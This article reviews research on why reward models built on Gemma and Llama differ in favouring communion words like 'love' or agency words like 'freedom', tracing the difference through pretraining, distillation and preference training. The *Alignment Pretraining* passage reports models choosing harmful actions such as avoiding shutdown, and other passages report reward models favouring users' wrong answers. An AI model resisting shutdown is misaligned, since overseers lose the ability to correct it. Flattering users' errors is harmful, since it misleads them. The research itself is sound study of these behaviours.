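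The longer answers resembled the single tokens in some ways. The best two-token answer found for the greatest thing ever was "LOVE" after a pair of asterisks, the code for bold type, and one of the longer answers included "authentic Love". However, the reported searches appear to have used only the small Gemma-based model. They suggest that this model's high scores for "love" carry over to longer answers, but they can't show whether the difference from Llama does too.

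Formatting also affects the scores a lot. "LOVE" scored 4.562 alone and 9.047 with asterisks. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a judge would choose the version with asterisks about 99% of the time, which is implausible for any human judge.

The score of "freedom" as a whole answer may also differ from what the word would add in the middle of a paragraph. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that the scores of standard reward models are largely incoherent partway through a response and become meaningful only near its end. A one-word answer is a complete response, so this finding does not make its score meaningless.

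Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence and the styles of particular language models. An advantage of one-word answers is that they leave much less room for these biases to affect the score.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), by a co-author of the 2026 study, compared reward models' scores for words found only in African American Vernacular English and words found only in Standard American English. The dialect words scored higher on their own, but the models often penalised the dialect in full pieces of reasoning, by an amount that depended on the task and the model. A preference between agency and communion might also reverse between single words and full text, and only scores for full responses could rule that out.

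## Does the difference begin in pretraining?

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model and is then trained to score responses. If its leaning comes from the language model, that leaning should be present before this training. Christian and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the language models behind the two small reward models that ranked "LOVE" and "freedom" first. They found the same difference in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

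### Log probabilities of the two language models

The researchers used the same 54 questions as for the reward models. They recorded the log probability that each language model gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists, then took the median rank of each category for each question. For the positive questions, agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma. Both differences reversed for the negative questions.

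They tested the pattern with an analysis of variance. Its *F* statistic compares the variation that a pattern explains with the variation left over, and is usually close to 1 if there is no real pattern. The interaction between model, word category and type of question had an *F* of 58.3 in the instruction-tuned versions and 43.2 in the pretrained versions (p < .001 for both).

The 208 in the full notation, *F*(1, 208), comes from how the researchers counted their evidence. Two models, two categories and 54 questions give 216 medians, and the analysis uses eight degrees of freedom to estimate an average for each combination of model, category and positive or negative question, leaving 208. This counts every rewording as separate evidence. As with the ten reward models, the high *F* values therefore show only that the difference between these particular models is stable. They also give a rough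 size for the effect. Excluding variation explained by the other terms in the analysis, the interaction accounts for *F*/(*F* + 208) of the variation, or about 22% in the instruction-tuned versions and 17% in the pretrained ones.

The result for the pretrained versions matters more because they had not been through preference training. Google and Meta had already used it on the instruction-tuned versions, so a leaning found only there could have come from the companies' own preference data.

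However, a purely pretrained model may follow a question with another question, so a one-word answer may be an unlikely continuation. The 82 nouns were also in lower case, while the models usually seem to start an answer with a capital letter. The test therefore probably ranks many words that neither model would often produce in that form. The researchers needed another measure to find out which differences would show up in actual answers.

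### Treating the difference as a reward

Christian and colleagues derived this measure from the formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the exponential of β times the reward and divides the result by *Z*<sub>x</sub>. Developers normally know the reward and want the new model. But if both models are known, the same formula gives the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

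$$\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x) + \beta\, r(x,y) - \log Z_x$$

and solving for *r* gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z_x$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it doesn't affect which answers score highest. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that rewards that differ only by such a term imply the same preferences between answers and lead to the same trained model.

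This algebra works even if the training never happened. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the new one, *r* is the implicit reward, meaning the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. If Gemma answers "Freedom" with a probability of 0.05 and Llama with 0.60, the ratio is 12 and its logarithm is about 2.48. With β = 1, the implicit reward for "Freedom" is therefore about 2.48 plus the constant.

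Christian and colleagues print β in front of the log ratio where their own formula requires 1/β. They probably mixed their convention with that of Rafailov and colleagues, who use β for the strength of the penalty, so their exponential contains *r*/β and their log ratio is correctly multiplied by β. With β = 2, the correct value for "Freedom" is 1.24 plus the constant, while the printed formula gives 4.97 plus the constant. The error doesn't change the rankings, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order.

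An implicit reward exists for almost any two models with a shared vocabulary, so finding one is not evidence that the models differ in values. It is also not independent of the log probability test, since both use the same kind of probabilities. Its advantage is that researchers can search the whole shared vocabulary for the largest differences without choosing words in advance.

### The problem of rare tokens

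The raw log ratio is a poor guide to these differences because it depends only on proportions. Suppose Gemma gives a fragment of code a probability of one in a billion as an answer, and Llama gives it one in a million. Neither model would produce it in practice, but the ratio is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9, far above the 2.48 for "Freedom". Vocabularies contain many thousands of such tokens, which can fill both ends of the ranking.

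A model's design can also affect these ratios. According to Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the model replaces each final logit with 30 × tanh(logit/30), which keeps every logit between −30 and 30. This preserves the order of Gemma's tokens but shrinks the gaps between very likely and very unlikely ones. Some of the difference between Gemma and another model on rare tokens may therefore come from this limit.

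Other researchers had already met the same problem when generating text. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) describes a method that favours tokens to which a strong model assigns much higher probability than a weak model does. Implausible tokens can score highest on this measure, so the method chooses only among tokens at least a tenth as probable as the strong model's top choice.

Christian and colleagues keep every token but weight its log ratio by its average probability in the two models. If *p* is the probability in the first model and *q* the probability in the second, the mixture-weighted log ratio is

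$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

For "Freedom" in the example, the average probability is 0.325, and 0.325 × 2.48 is about 0.81. The score for the code fragment almost disappears:

| Token | *p* (Gemma) | *q* (Llama) | Log ratio | Mixture-weighted log ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 | 0.81 |
| Code fragment | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.0000035 |

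Swapping the two models only changes the sign of every score, so Gemma's favourites are at one end of the ranking and Llama's at the other. The weighted score is better understood as a measure of how visible a difference would be in the models' answers, because it is no longer the reward in the formula. With β = 1, using a score of 0.81 as the reward would multiply the weight of "Freedom" by about 2.2, but turning Gemma into Llama takes a factor of 12.

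### Testing the measure on a known difference

To check the measure, the researchers created a model with a known preference. They trained Gemma 2 2B to answer 36 positive questions with ten words from the authority virtues in the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". Training made 50 passes through the resulting 360 examples. Afterwards, the model answered each of the nine questions held back for testing with one of the ten words.

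The researchers then compared the original and altered models using eight candidate measures, including the raw log ratio and versions with different weights. A good measure should put the ten words in its top ten. Four measures did so when the test used the same chat formatting as the training. Without that formatting, the mixture-weighted ratio tied with a version weighted only by *q* and outperformed the others. The researchers report in the main text that the mixture-weighted ratio outperformed every alternative, but they describe this tie in the appendix. They chose the mixture-weighted version because it treats the two models symmetrically.

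This was a fairly easy test, because the training had produced a strong preference for ten particular words, and the two models had the same vocabulary and almost the same habits. The test shows that the measure can find a large change in values within one model, but not how well it separates values from other differences between two companies' models, such as formatting and the way they split words.

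### From "Freedom" to "Love"

The researchers then applied the measure to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The two models' vocabularies share 85,517 tokens. "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama, with a score of 0.504. The token that most distinguished Gemma was a pair of asterisks, the code for bold type, at −0.506, and "Love" was second at −0.386. "Hope", "Life" and "Connection" were also close to Gemma's end of the ranking.

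The rest of the list fits the contrast between agency and communion less well. "Beauty", "Information" and "Knowledge" were among Llama's fifteen most distinctive tokens, and none is clearly about achievement or independence. "Friend" ranked sixth and "Har" seventh, probably from "Friendship" and "Harmony", which are both communion words. Gemma's larger vocabulary may contain some of these words as single tokens that Llama lacks. The comparison would then count Llama's first fragment but leave out Gemma's whole word, so the fragment would look distinctive of Llama even if both models gave the answer equally often. "Freedom" and "Love" avoid this problem because they are single tokens in both vocabularies.

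Christian and colleagues suggest that the contrast between agency and communion may be among the largest differences between the two models. Their question is too narrow to support that. They asked for the greatest thing in one word, so most sensible answers are names of things people value.

By contrast, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) had a model respond to everyday prompts and looked for the points where another model's token probabilities differed most. The differences were mainly superficial, such as one model using headings where the other used bold type. The asterisks at the bottom of the Gemma and Llama ranking are a difference of this kind.

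*Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's logits before and after fine-tuning, at every position in 1,000 samples of web text, to find out what the fine-tuning changed. A similar comparison of Gemma and Llama could show whether their difference extends beyond questions about the greatest thing, although their different vocabularies would make the comparison harder.

### Larger models

The researchers repeated the comparison for every pairing of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion parameters) with a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion). "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs, so the difference is not limited to the two small models. "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens, and "Freedom" was among the highest in 17 pairs.

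The 21 pairs reuse the same three Gemma models and seven Llama models, and some of the Llama models were derived from others, so the pairs are not independent confirmations. All the comparisons used the same question. They also used instruction-tuned models, so they don't test pretraining directly.

The gap between the two words also grew with the size of the Gemma model, whichever Llama model the researchers compared it with. With one exception, it grew with the size of the Llama model too. The published scores for Llama 3.2 3B show what lies behind part of this trend:

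| Compared with Llama 3.2 3B | "Freedom" | "Love" | Bold marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.504 | −0.386 | −0.506 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.830 | −0.620 | −0.007 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.294 | −0.644 | −0.001 |

Llama's probabilities are the same in every row, so all the changes come from Gemma. If Llama answers "Freedom" 40% of the time, the scores in the first column would mean that the three Gemma models do so about 4%, 0.7% and 0.06% of the time. Going from 9 to 27 billion parameters adds more to the score than going from 2 to 9 billion, although it would change fewer than one answer in a hundred. Weighting by average probability removes tokens that are rare in both models, but a token that is common in one and almost absent from the other can still get a very high score.

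Formatting probably explains part of the change for "Love". Gemma 2 2B often seems to begin its answer with the bold marker, and the measure counts only the first token, so it misses any "Love" after the marker. The larger Gemma models rarely use the marker here, which leaves more probability for "Love" as the first token. The direction of the difference is the same at every size, but the evidence that larger models lean more strongly is much weaker.

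### How Google and Meta made the small models

The log probability test places the difference in the pretrained weights. But "pretraining" covers many decisions, including which text to collect, what to filter out and how to split words into tokens. It can also include learning from another model, which is how both companies made the small models in the test.

In knowledge distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token, not just to predict the one that came next. Suppose a document contains the phrase "the greatest thing in the world is chocolate". Ordinary pretraining would make "chocolate" more probable. A teacher might give "love" a probability of 0.3 at that point and "chocolate" only 0.01, and the student would learn to match those probabilities instead. The student can therefore pick up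 the teacher's leaning even from text that doesn't express it.

| Model | Pretraining text (trillions of tokens) | How it learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | Distillation from a larger model |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | Distillation from a larger model |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13 | From scratch, by predicting the next token |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Up to 9 | Cut down from Llama 3.1 8B, then distillation |

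According to Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company removed parts of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 network, then trained the smaller model with the logits of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. Meta's model card, *Llama-3.2-1B*, describes the text only as a new mix of publicly available online data. Google's description of its data is equally general, mentioning web documents, code and science articles, mostly in English.

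So the leanings of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B may come from their teachers, though that wouldn't explain where the teachers got them. If a teacher had been through instruction tuning or preference training, some effects of those stages could reach a student that is officially only pretrained. Google describes Gemma's teacher simply as a large language model, which doesn't tell us whether it had either kind of training.

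Distillation may not preserve a teacher's leanings either. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a student can perform well and still make predictions substantially different from its teacher's. Compressing a model can also change its social biases in ways that ordinary performance tests don't detect.

Gemma 2 27B is the best evidence that distillation in pretraining is not the whole explanation, since Google pretrained it without distillation and it still differs greatly from Llama. But the comparison used the instruction-tuned version. Google's instruction tuning for Gemma 2 relied mostly on synthetic responses written by a larger model, so the 27B model could have learned to answer "Love" at that stage. Running the log probability test on the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B and a large pretrained Llama would help to settle whether the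 difference existed before instruction tuning.

### Data, filtering and tokenisation

Training text is the most obvious remaining cause, and a controlled experiment shows that it can change a model's preferences by itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding being shut down. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding about 1% of extra text, in which AI systems behaved well, lowered this to 9%. Filtering out most text about AI instead lowered it to 31%.

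Part of the effect survived later training. After identical instruction tuning and preference training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on extra positive text chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Negative text had a less predictable effect. It raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51% before the later training, but afterward that model chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary one.

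These changes were much more targeted than any likely difference between the texts used to train Gemma and Llama. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each scenario in their main test, though the positive text also helped in scenarios for which they had written none. Their experiment shows that data can cause a difference in preferences, but it doesn't establish that data caused the difference between Gemma and Llama.

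Studies of models with public training data give some idea of how much ordinary collections of text might differ. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the political stances of three model families with those in their training text. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the average correlation between the two was 0.88, and most of the pattern was already present before instruction tuning.

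However, the average correlation between the pretraining collections was also high, at 0.96. A model's stances would match another model's training text almost as well as its own, so the 0.88 is weak evidence that each model learned from its particular collection. If the texts behind Gemma and Llama are equally alike, any difference in data would have to be fairly subtle. A subtle difference could still be enough to explain why the models differ, because Ceron and colleagues found that collections with the same overall stance differed in how strong that stance was on some issues. Gemma and Llama also differ in degree, since both families usually rank "love" highly.

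When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the sources of particular answers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the public training text of OLMo 2 for phrases from the model's moral reasoning. Most matches came from pretraining data, but they were concentrated in the model's explanations rather than its final decisions. Finding a phrase in the data therefore doesn't establish why the model reached its conclusion. Outside researchers can't run this search for Gemma 2 or Llama 3.2 because Google and Meta have not published the training text.

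Tokenisation could affect both what the models learn and what the test measures. All 82 nouns in the log probability test are single tokens in both vocabularies, but a token can also be the beginning of a longer word. If a model splits "friendship" into "friend" and "ship", its probability for "friend" includes the probability of writing "friendship". A model with "friendship" as a single token has separate probabilities for the two words. Gemma's vocabulary is about twice as large as Llama's, so this probably affects some nouns more in Llama than in Gemma. But tokenisation could produce the whole pattern only if it affected agency and communion words differently, and in opposite directions for the best and worst things.

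Gemma 3, the next generation, could provide a partial check. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar distillation method but a different tokeniser, with images and more multilingual text added to the training data. If Gemma 3 still leaned towards communion, the old tokeniser would be an unlikely cause. If it did not, any of several changes could be the reason. Separating them would take an experiment like that of Tice and colleagues, with models that differ only in their text, tokeniser or teacher. Each pretraining run in that study took about 20,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips.

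## Does preference training remove the difference?

The published "LOVE" and "freedom" reward models shared a developer and preference data but started from different language models. Their different word rankings suggested that preference data does not fully determine a reward model's scores. But this was only one pair, and comparisons among the other published models often involved different developers and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The difference between the two shrank during training but remained in most runs.

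### Identical training for both models

The researchers started from the instruction-tuned versions and used the standard Bradley-Terry loss. They trained one Llama-based and one Gemma-based model on Skywork's collection of about 77,000 preference pairs. They trained others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a separate collection of about 850,000. Each run went through its data twice and updated the model after every 16 pairs, so the Skywork runs took about 9,600 steps.

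Every 1,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the model and scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how the two models ranked the agency and communion words that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

To save computation, they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. A language model's layers consist largely of matrices, or grids of numbers. The method replaces a matrix *W* with

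$$W + s\,BA$$

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner matrices that training can change, and *s* is a fixed scale. If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains nine million numbers. At the researchers' setting, a rank of 32, *B* and *A* together contain 32 × (3,000 + 3,000) = 192,000, or about 2% as many. Training that adjusts every parameter has more room to change the model, so it might remove more of the base model's leaning.

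### How the gap changed

At the first checkpoint, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based model did. This gap was widest then and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The ranks of both categories settled about a third of the way through the Skywork runs, but the two models still differed. Murthy and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in a study of politeness, where differences between base models narrowed but did not disappear.

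By the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, each model had already processed 16,000 pairs, so the initial leaning may have been stronger than anything on the curve. Scores from before training would not reveal that leaning, because the layer that produces them starts with random numbers.

Each model finished its first pass through the Skywork data at about step 4,800 and then saw the same pairs again. Most of the flat part of the curve therefore shows only that repeating those pairs doesn't close the gap, and new pairs might still do so.

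Both models kept learning after step 4,000. Kendall's τ between the token rankings at that step and those at the end of training was about 0.75 for the Llama-based model and 0.85 for the Gemma-based one. For the Llama-based model, this means that about one pair of tokens in eight changed order, but the typical ranks of agency and communion words hardly moved.

### Which words moved

Christian and colleagues also looked for the listed words whose ranks changed most between the first and last checkpoints. In the Gemma-based model, agency words such as "choice" rose and communion words such as "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model, "compromises", "marriages" and "families" rose, while "accuracy" and "decision" fell. The models moved towards each other, as we would expect if training were gradually overriding what they had inherited from their base models.

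Some of these changes may have little to do with values. "Teachers" and "volunteers" are people, so they are odd answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a model could lower them for that reason alone. The rise of "compromises" is harder to explain.

The highest-ranked tokens did not reproduce the contrast between "love" and "freedom". At the end of the Skywork run, the Gemma-based model's top five tokens were two forms of "wonder", two of "sonder", and "Possibility". The Llama-based model's were "groot" (Dutch for "big" or "great"), "LOVE", "SUCCESS" with a full stop in front, "LIFE" and "imagination". "LOVE" was therefore in the top five only for the Llama-based model, the reverse of what the published pair would suggest. The controlled runs confirm that the two families rank whole categories of words differently, but not that a Gemma-based reward model will put "love" first.

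### Results that point in different directions

The gap between Llama and Gemma was smaller in the runs with more data. Christian and colleagues conclude that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome the gap, and that the source of the data makes little difference. They plot the gaps but don't state their sizes. Only the runs with 106,000 pairs used more than 100,000, so the estimate depends on just two reward models.

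They also repeated the experiment with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and compared their own models with published ones that had learned from far more data. The results do not fit a simple rule that more data removes the difference:

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Training method | Gap at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Standard | Still open |
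| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Standard | Largely closed |
| Llama and Qwen | 13,000 to 106,000 | Standard | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma | More than 630,000 | Regularised, then standard | Wide |

The Qwen-based model leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have grown. According to the paper's main text, Qwen still differed from both Gemma and Llama after 100,000 pairs, but the appendix lists only Llama. The main text is probably right, because if the Gemma-based and Llama-based models had nearly converged, a model far from one would also be far from the other.

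The Qwen result also changes how we can interpret the second row of the table. The Qwen-based model learned from the same 106,000 pairs as the Gemma and Llama models but reached a different result, so the agreement between Gemma and Llama doesn't show that they learned the judges' preferences. The experiment included no human ranking of agency and communion words to compare the models with.

### Reward models that keep their language ability

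The models in the last row come from the series that includes the published "LOVE" and "freedom" pair. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, describe the method behind them. A new scoring layer full of random numbers can distort the useful representations that a language model already has. To prevent this, they keep the original layer that predicts tokens and train the model on two tasks at once:

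$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

*L*<sub>reward</sub> is the usual penalty for scoring the wrong response higher. *L*<sub>text</sub> is the regulariser, which penalises the model for generating text poorly. In the version they found most reliable, it grows when the model gives the preferred response a low probability. The number α sets the balance between the two.

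With 400,000 training pairs and an early Gemma model as the base, the method raised accuracy only from 72.1% to 73.2% on comparisons like those in training, but from 73.4% to 79.8% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Freezing the language model and training only a new scoring layer gave an accuracy of just 66.4% on the same test. Training a good reward model apparently requires changing the base model, but only to a limited extent.

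The regulariser that helps a reward model judge unfamiliar responses might also preserve its leaning towards agency or communion. That could explain the wide gap, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the published models also learned from a different mixture of data and finished with a standard training stage on Skywork's pairs. Training the same base models on the same 632,000 pairs without the regulariser would show whether it is responsible. If the gap remained, the estimate that 100,000 pairs are enough would look much less general.

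### How far the experiment reaches

The controlled models have only two or three billion parameters. Larger Gemma and Llama models may differ more, judging by the comparison of log probabilities, so they might need more data to converge, but nobody has tested this. The researchers also appear to have trained each combination of base model and data only once, so the effect of chance is unknown.

More data also meant longer training. Two passes take about 1,600 steps with 13,000 pairs and about 13,000 steps with 106,000 pairs. The flat Skywork curve suggests that extra steps alone would not have closed the gap, but a direct test would hold the number of steps fixed.

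The training curves are also based on only one question. Without also asking each checkpoint about the worst thing, we can't tell whether training reduced a difference in the models' values or in how they treat common words.

All three base models date from 2024. No one appears to have published a replication of these training runs on newer families such as Gemma 3 or Qwen3, so it is unknown whether reward models built on those families would differ in the same way or need the same amount of data.

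### Why preference data may leave values alone

Preference data can correct a model's leaning toward agency or communion only if the judges' choices are related to it. Most pairs consist of two answers to an ordinary request, such as help with an email, and judges usually choose the clearer or more accurate one. If agency and communion words are each as common in winning responses as in losing ones, thousands of such pairs may teach a model almost nothing about which kind to prefer.

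Something similar seems to happen when developers train assistants directly. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked language models' stances on contested topics such as abortion. After instruction tuning, the researchers trained Llama-based models on two popular preference datasets, using several algorithms and three passes through the data. The models' stances hardly changed, and the small changes came early. The study measured explicit opinions rather than rankings of single words, but it also suggests that ordinary preference data mostly leaves earlier leanings in place.

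Differences in ability can persist even with much more data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained 120 reward models under controlled conditions on several base models. Their combined data set had about 350,000 pairs, more than three times the largest amount in Christian and colleagues' runs. The best reward models trained on it from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had almost the same overall accuracy, at 72.8% and 73.3%. But they differed by about ten points in mathematics, where the Qwen-based model was better (71.6% against 61.7%), and in safety, where the Llama-based one was (89.6% against 79.8%).

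Malik and colleagues also had their reward models score replies from eight language models to 977 requests. Reward models tended to rank replies from their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. This is a preference for familiar writing rather than for communion or agency, but it shows that a base model can influence scores for full responses, which the one-word experiments can't show.

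### Biases that persist across base models

Other biases appear whichever base model the developer chooses. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour an answer because the user has suggested it. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, then added a wrong answer to the user's message. Ideally, the model would never favour the wrong answer. These were the rates for four recent models:

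| Developer | Base model | Favoured the user's wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 24% |
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 0.6B | 43% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |

The three Skywork models share a training method. At eight billion parameters, changing their base from Qwen to Llama made a seven-point difference, while the two developers' models on the same Llama base differed by 27 points. For this bias, the base model seems to matter less than what the developer does with it. So we can't assume that a persistent bias in a reward model comes from pretraining.

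Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, closely examined five leading reward models, built on Llama, Mistral and InternLM2, for social stereotypes. The models generally preferred text that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred stereotypical text about gender and professions. Averaging over all four categories made some biased models look neutral.

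They also tested whether better reward models are less biased, using 24 models with published RewardBench scores. Higher scores correlated positively with avoiding racial (0.56) and religious (0.52) stereotypes, but negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). One explanation is that developers have focused more on race and religion in their safety data. If so, preference training can change a social leaning when the data address it, and developers may not have addressed agency and communion.

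### Ways to reduce a bias

None of the methods below has been aimed at agency and communion, but they show how much developers can change without collecting hundreds of thousands of new pairs. Fein and colleagues edit the model's internal state. To find a direction for hedging, for instance, they average the internal states for answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure" and subtract the average for the same answers stated directly. If *p* is this direction, scaled to length one, and *h* is the internal state for a new response, the edited state is

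$$h_{\text{edited}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The edit removes the part of *h* along *p*, and the scoring layer uses the rest. Similar edits reduced biases related to length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones.

The right strength of the edit varied from model to model. In a related test of whether higher stated confidence correlated with correct answers, a full-strength edit raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's larger Qwen-based model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork's Llama-based model.

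In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) change only a reward model's final scoring layer and choose which biases to correct for each new set of responses. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points on difficult comparisons in which the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted, and by 18.0 and 6.9 points on two other tests of bias. The five included the Llama-based model that ranked "freedom" first, whose accuracy on the difficult comparisons rose from 48.9% to 54.1%. The researchers corrected for features such as length, confidence and flattery, so this improvement doesn't show whether the model's preference for "freedom" changed.

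Another approach changes how much each training pair counts. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used the same Skywork collection as Christian and colleagues. The researchers estimated how giving each pair more weight would affect a Gemma 2 9B reward model's errors, then trained the model again with new weights. For about 5% of the pairs, the calculated weight was negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where style favours the worse response. It fell by about as much on those where style favours the better response, as we would expect if the original model had relied on style.

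They then used the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train other models, without recalculating them:

| Base model | Gain on the difficult comparisons (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (original) | 14.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 |

The gain for Llama had a standard error of 1.6 points, so it may be close to zero. A method that edits a model's internal features gained 9.2 points on one Llama-based reward model, so such models can improve on this test. The pairs that teach a Gemma model to rely on length seem to differ somewhat from those that teach a Llama model to do so. This fits Christian and colleagues' finding that the same data can leave different base models with different preferences, and suggests that developers would have to adjust data for agency and communion separately for each model family.

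Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.2 3B assistant with a reward model and subtracted points for long responses. The responses became shorter, but the assistant became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. When it was trained without the length penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change.

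They argue that tests on a fixed set of responses can't detect such a shift, because training leads the assistant to produce responses unlike those in the test. None of the 30 papers on reducing bias that they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule it out. So a developer who lowered the scores of agency words until two reward models matched would need to train an assistant with the adjusted reward model and see what else had changed.

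## Do other measurements find the same leanings?

Almost all the evidence in the previous sections on language models' preferences comes from single words. People mostly use assistants for longer tasks, such as getting advice or feedback, and several studies have measured related values in settings closer to these. Some also find lasting differences between model families, but the studies' results differ on whether models favour communion. None was designed to compare Gemma with Llama, so they test the central finding only indirectly.

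### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tested language models in situations where honesty and kindness conflict. In one, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's real opinion as a rating from one to five stars, and the model picks which of eight phrases, such as "not amazing", the expert would say.

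To interpret the choices, the researchers used a mathematical model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had published in 2020 to explain how people talk. The speaker in this model has three aims: to be informative, to be kind, and to come across as having a certain balance of the two. The value of saying a phrase *u* when the true rating is *s* is

$$U(u,s) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \log P(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, E[s \mid u] + \omega_{\text{pre}} \log P(\varphi \mid u)$$

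In the first term, *P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that the listener works out the true rating from the phrase. In the second, *E*[*s* | *u*] is the rating the listener would infer on average, which stands for how good the phrase makes them feel. The third term uses φ, the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). The three weights (ω) are shares of a whole, so more weight on one aim leaves less for the others. The speaker chooses each phrase with a probability proportional to *e* to the power α*U*, where α sets how reliably the speaker chooses the best phrase.

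Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" gives that rating a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. For "not amazing", the figures are 0.3 and 2.3. If we leave out the third aim, a speaker with weights of 0.7 for information and 0.3 for kindness values "terrible" at 0.20 and "not amazing" at −0.15. With equal weights, the values are 0.49 and 0.55, so the speaker prefers "not amazing". People trying to be both informative and kind do tend to use such indirect phrases for bad cakes. Murthy and colleagues started with a language model's choices and inferred the weights that best explain them.

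They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on two preference datasets. UltraFeedback contains synthetic judgements that emphasise truthfulness and following instructions, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains human judgements that emphasise helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each pairing of model and dataset separately with direct preference optimisation and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on a reward model, for a total of eight configurations. They estimated the weights repeatedly during training.

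With both datasets and both algorithms, Qwen gave more weight to information and less to appearances than Llama did. It also generally ended up with less weight on kindness, though this difference was smaller. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more weight on kindness, but the two base models did not converge. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training.

The algorithm mattered mainly for φ. With PPO, φ ended near 0.7 for all four combinations of model and data, while with direct preference optimisation it ended close to 1 for Qwen and lower for Llama. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is the RLHFlow model among the ten that Christian and colleagues studied. Sharing a reward model may have made the assistants' φ values more similar, but there was no second reward model for comparison.

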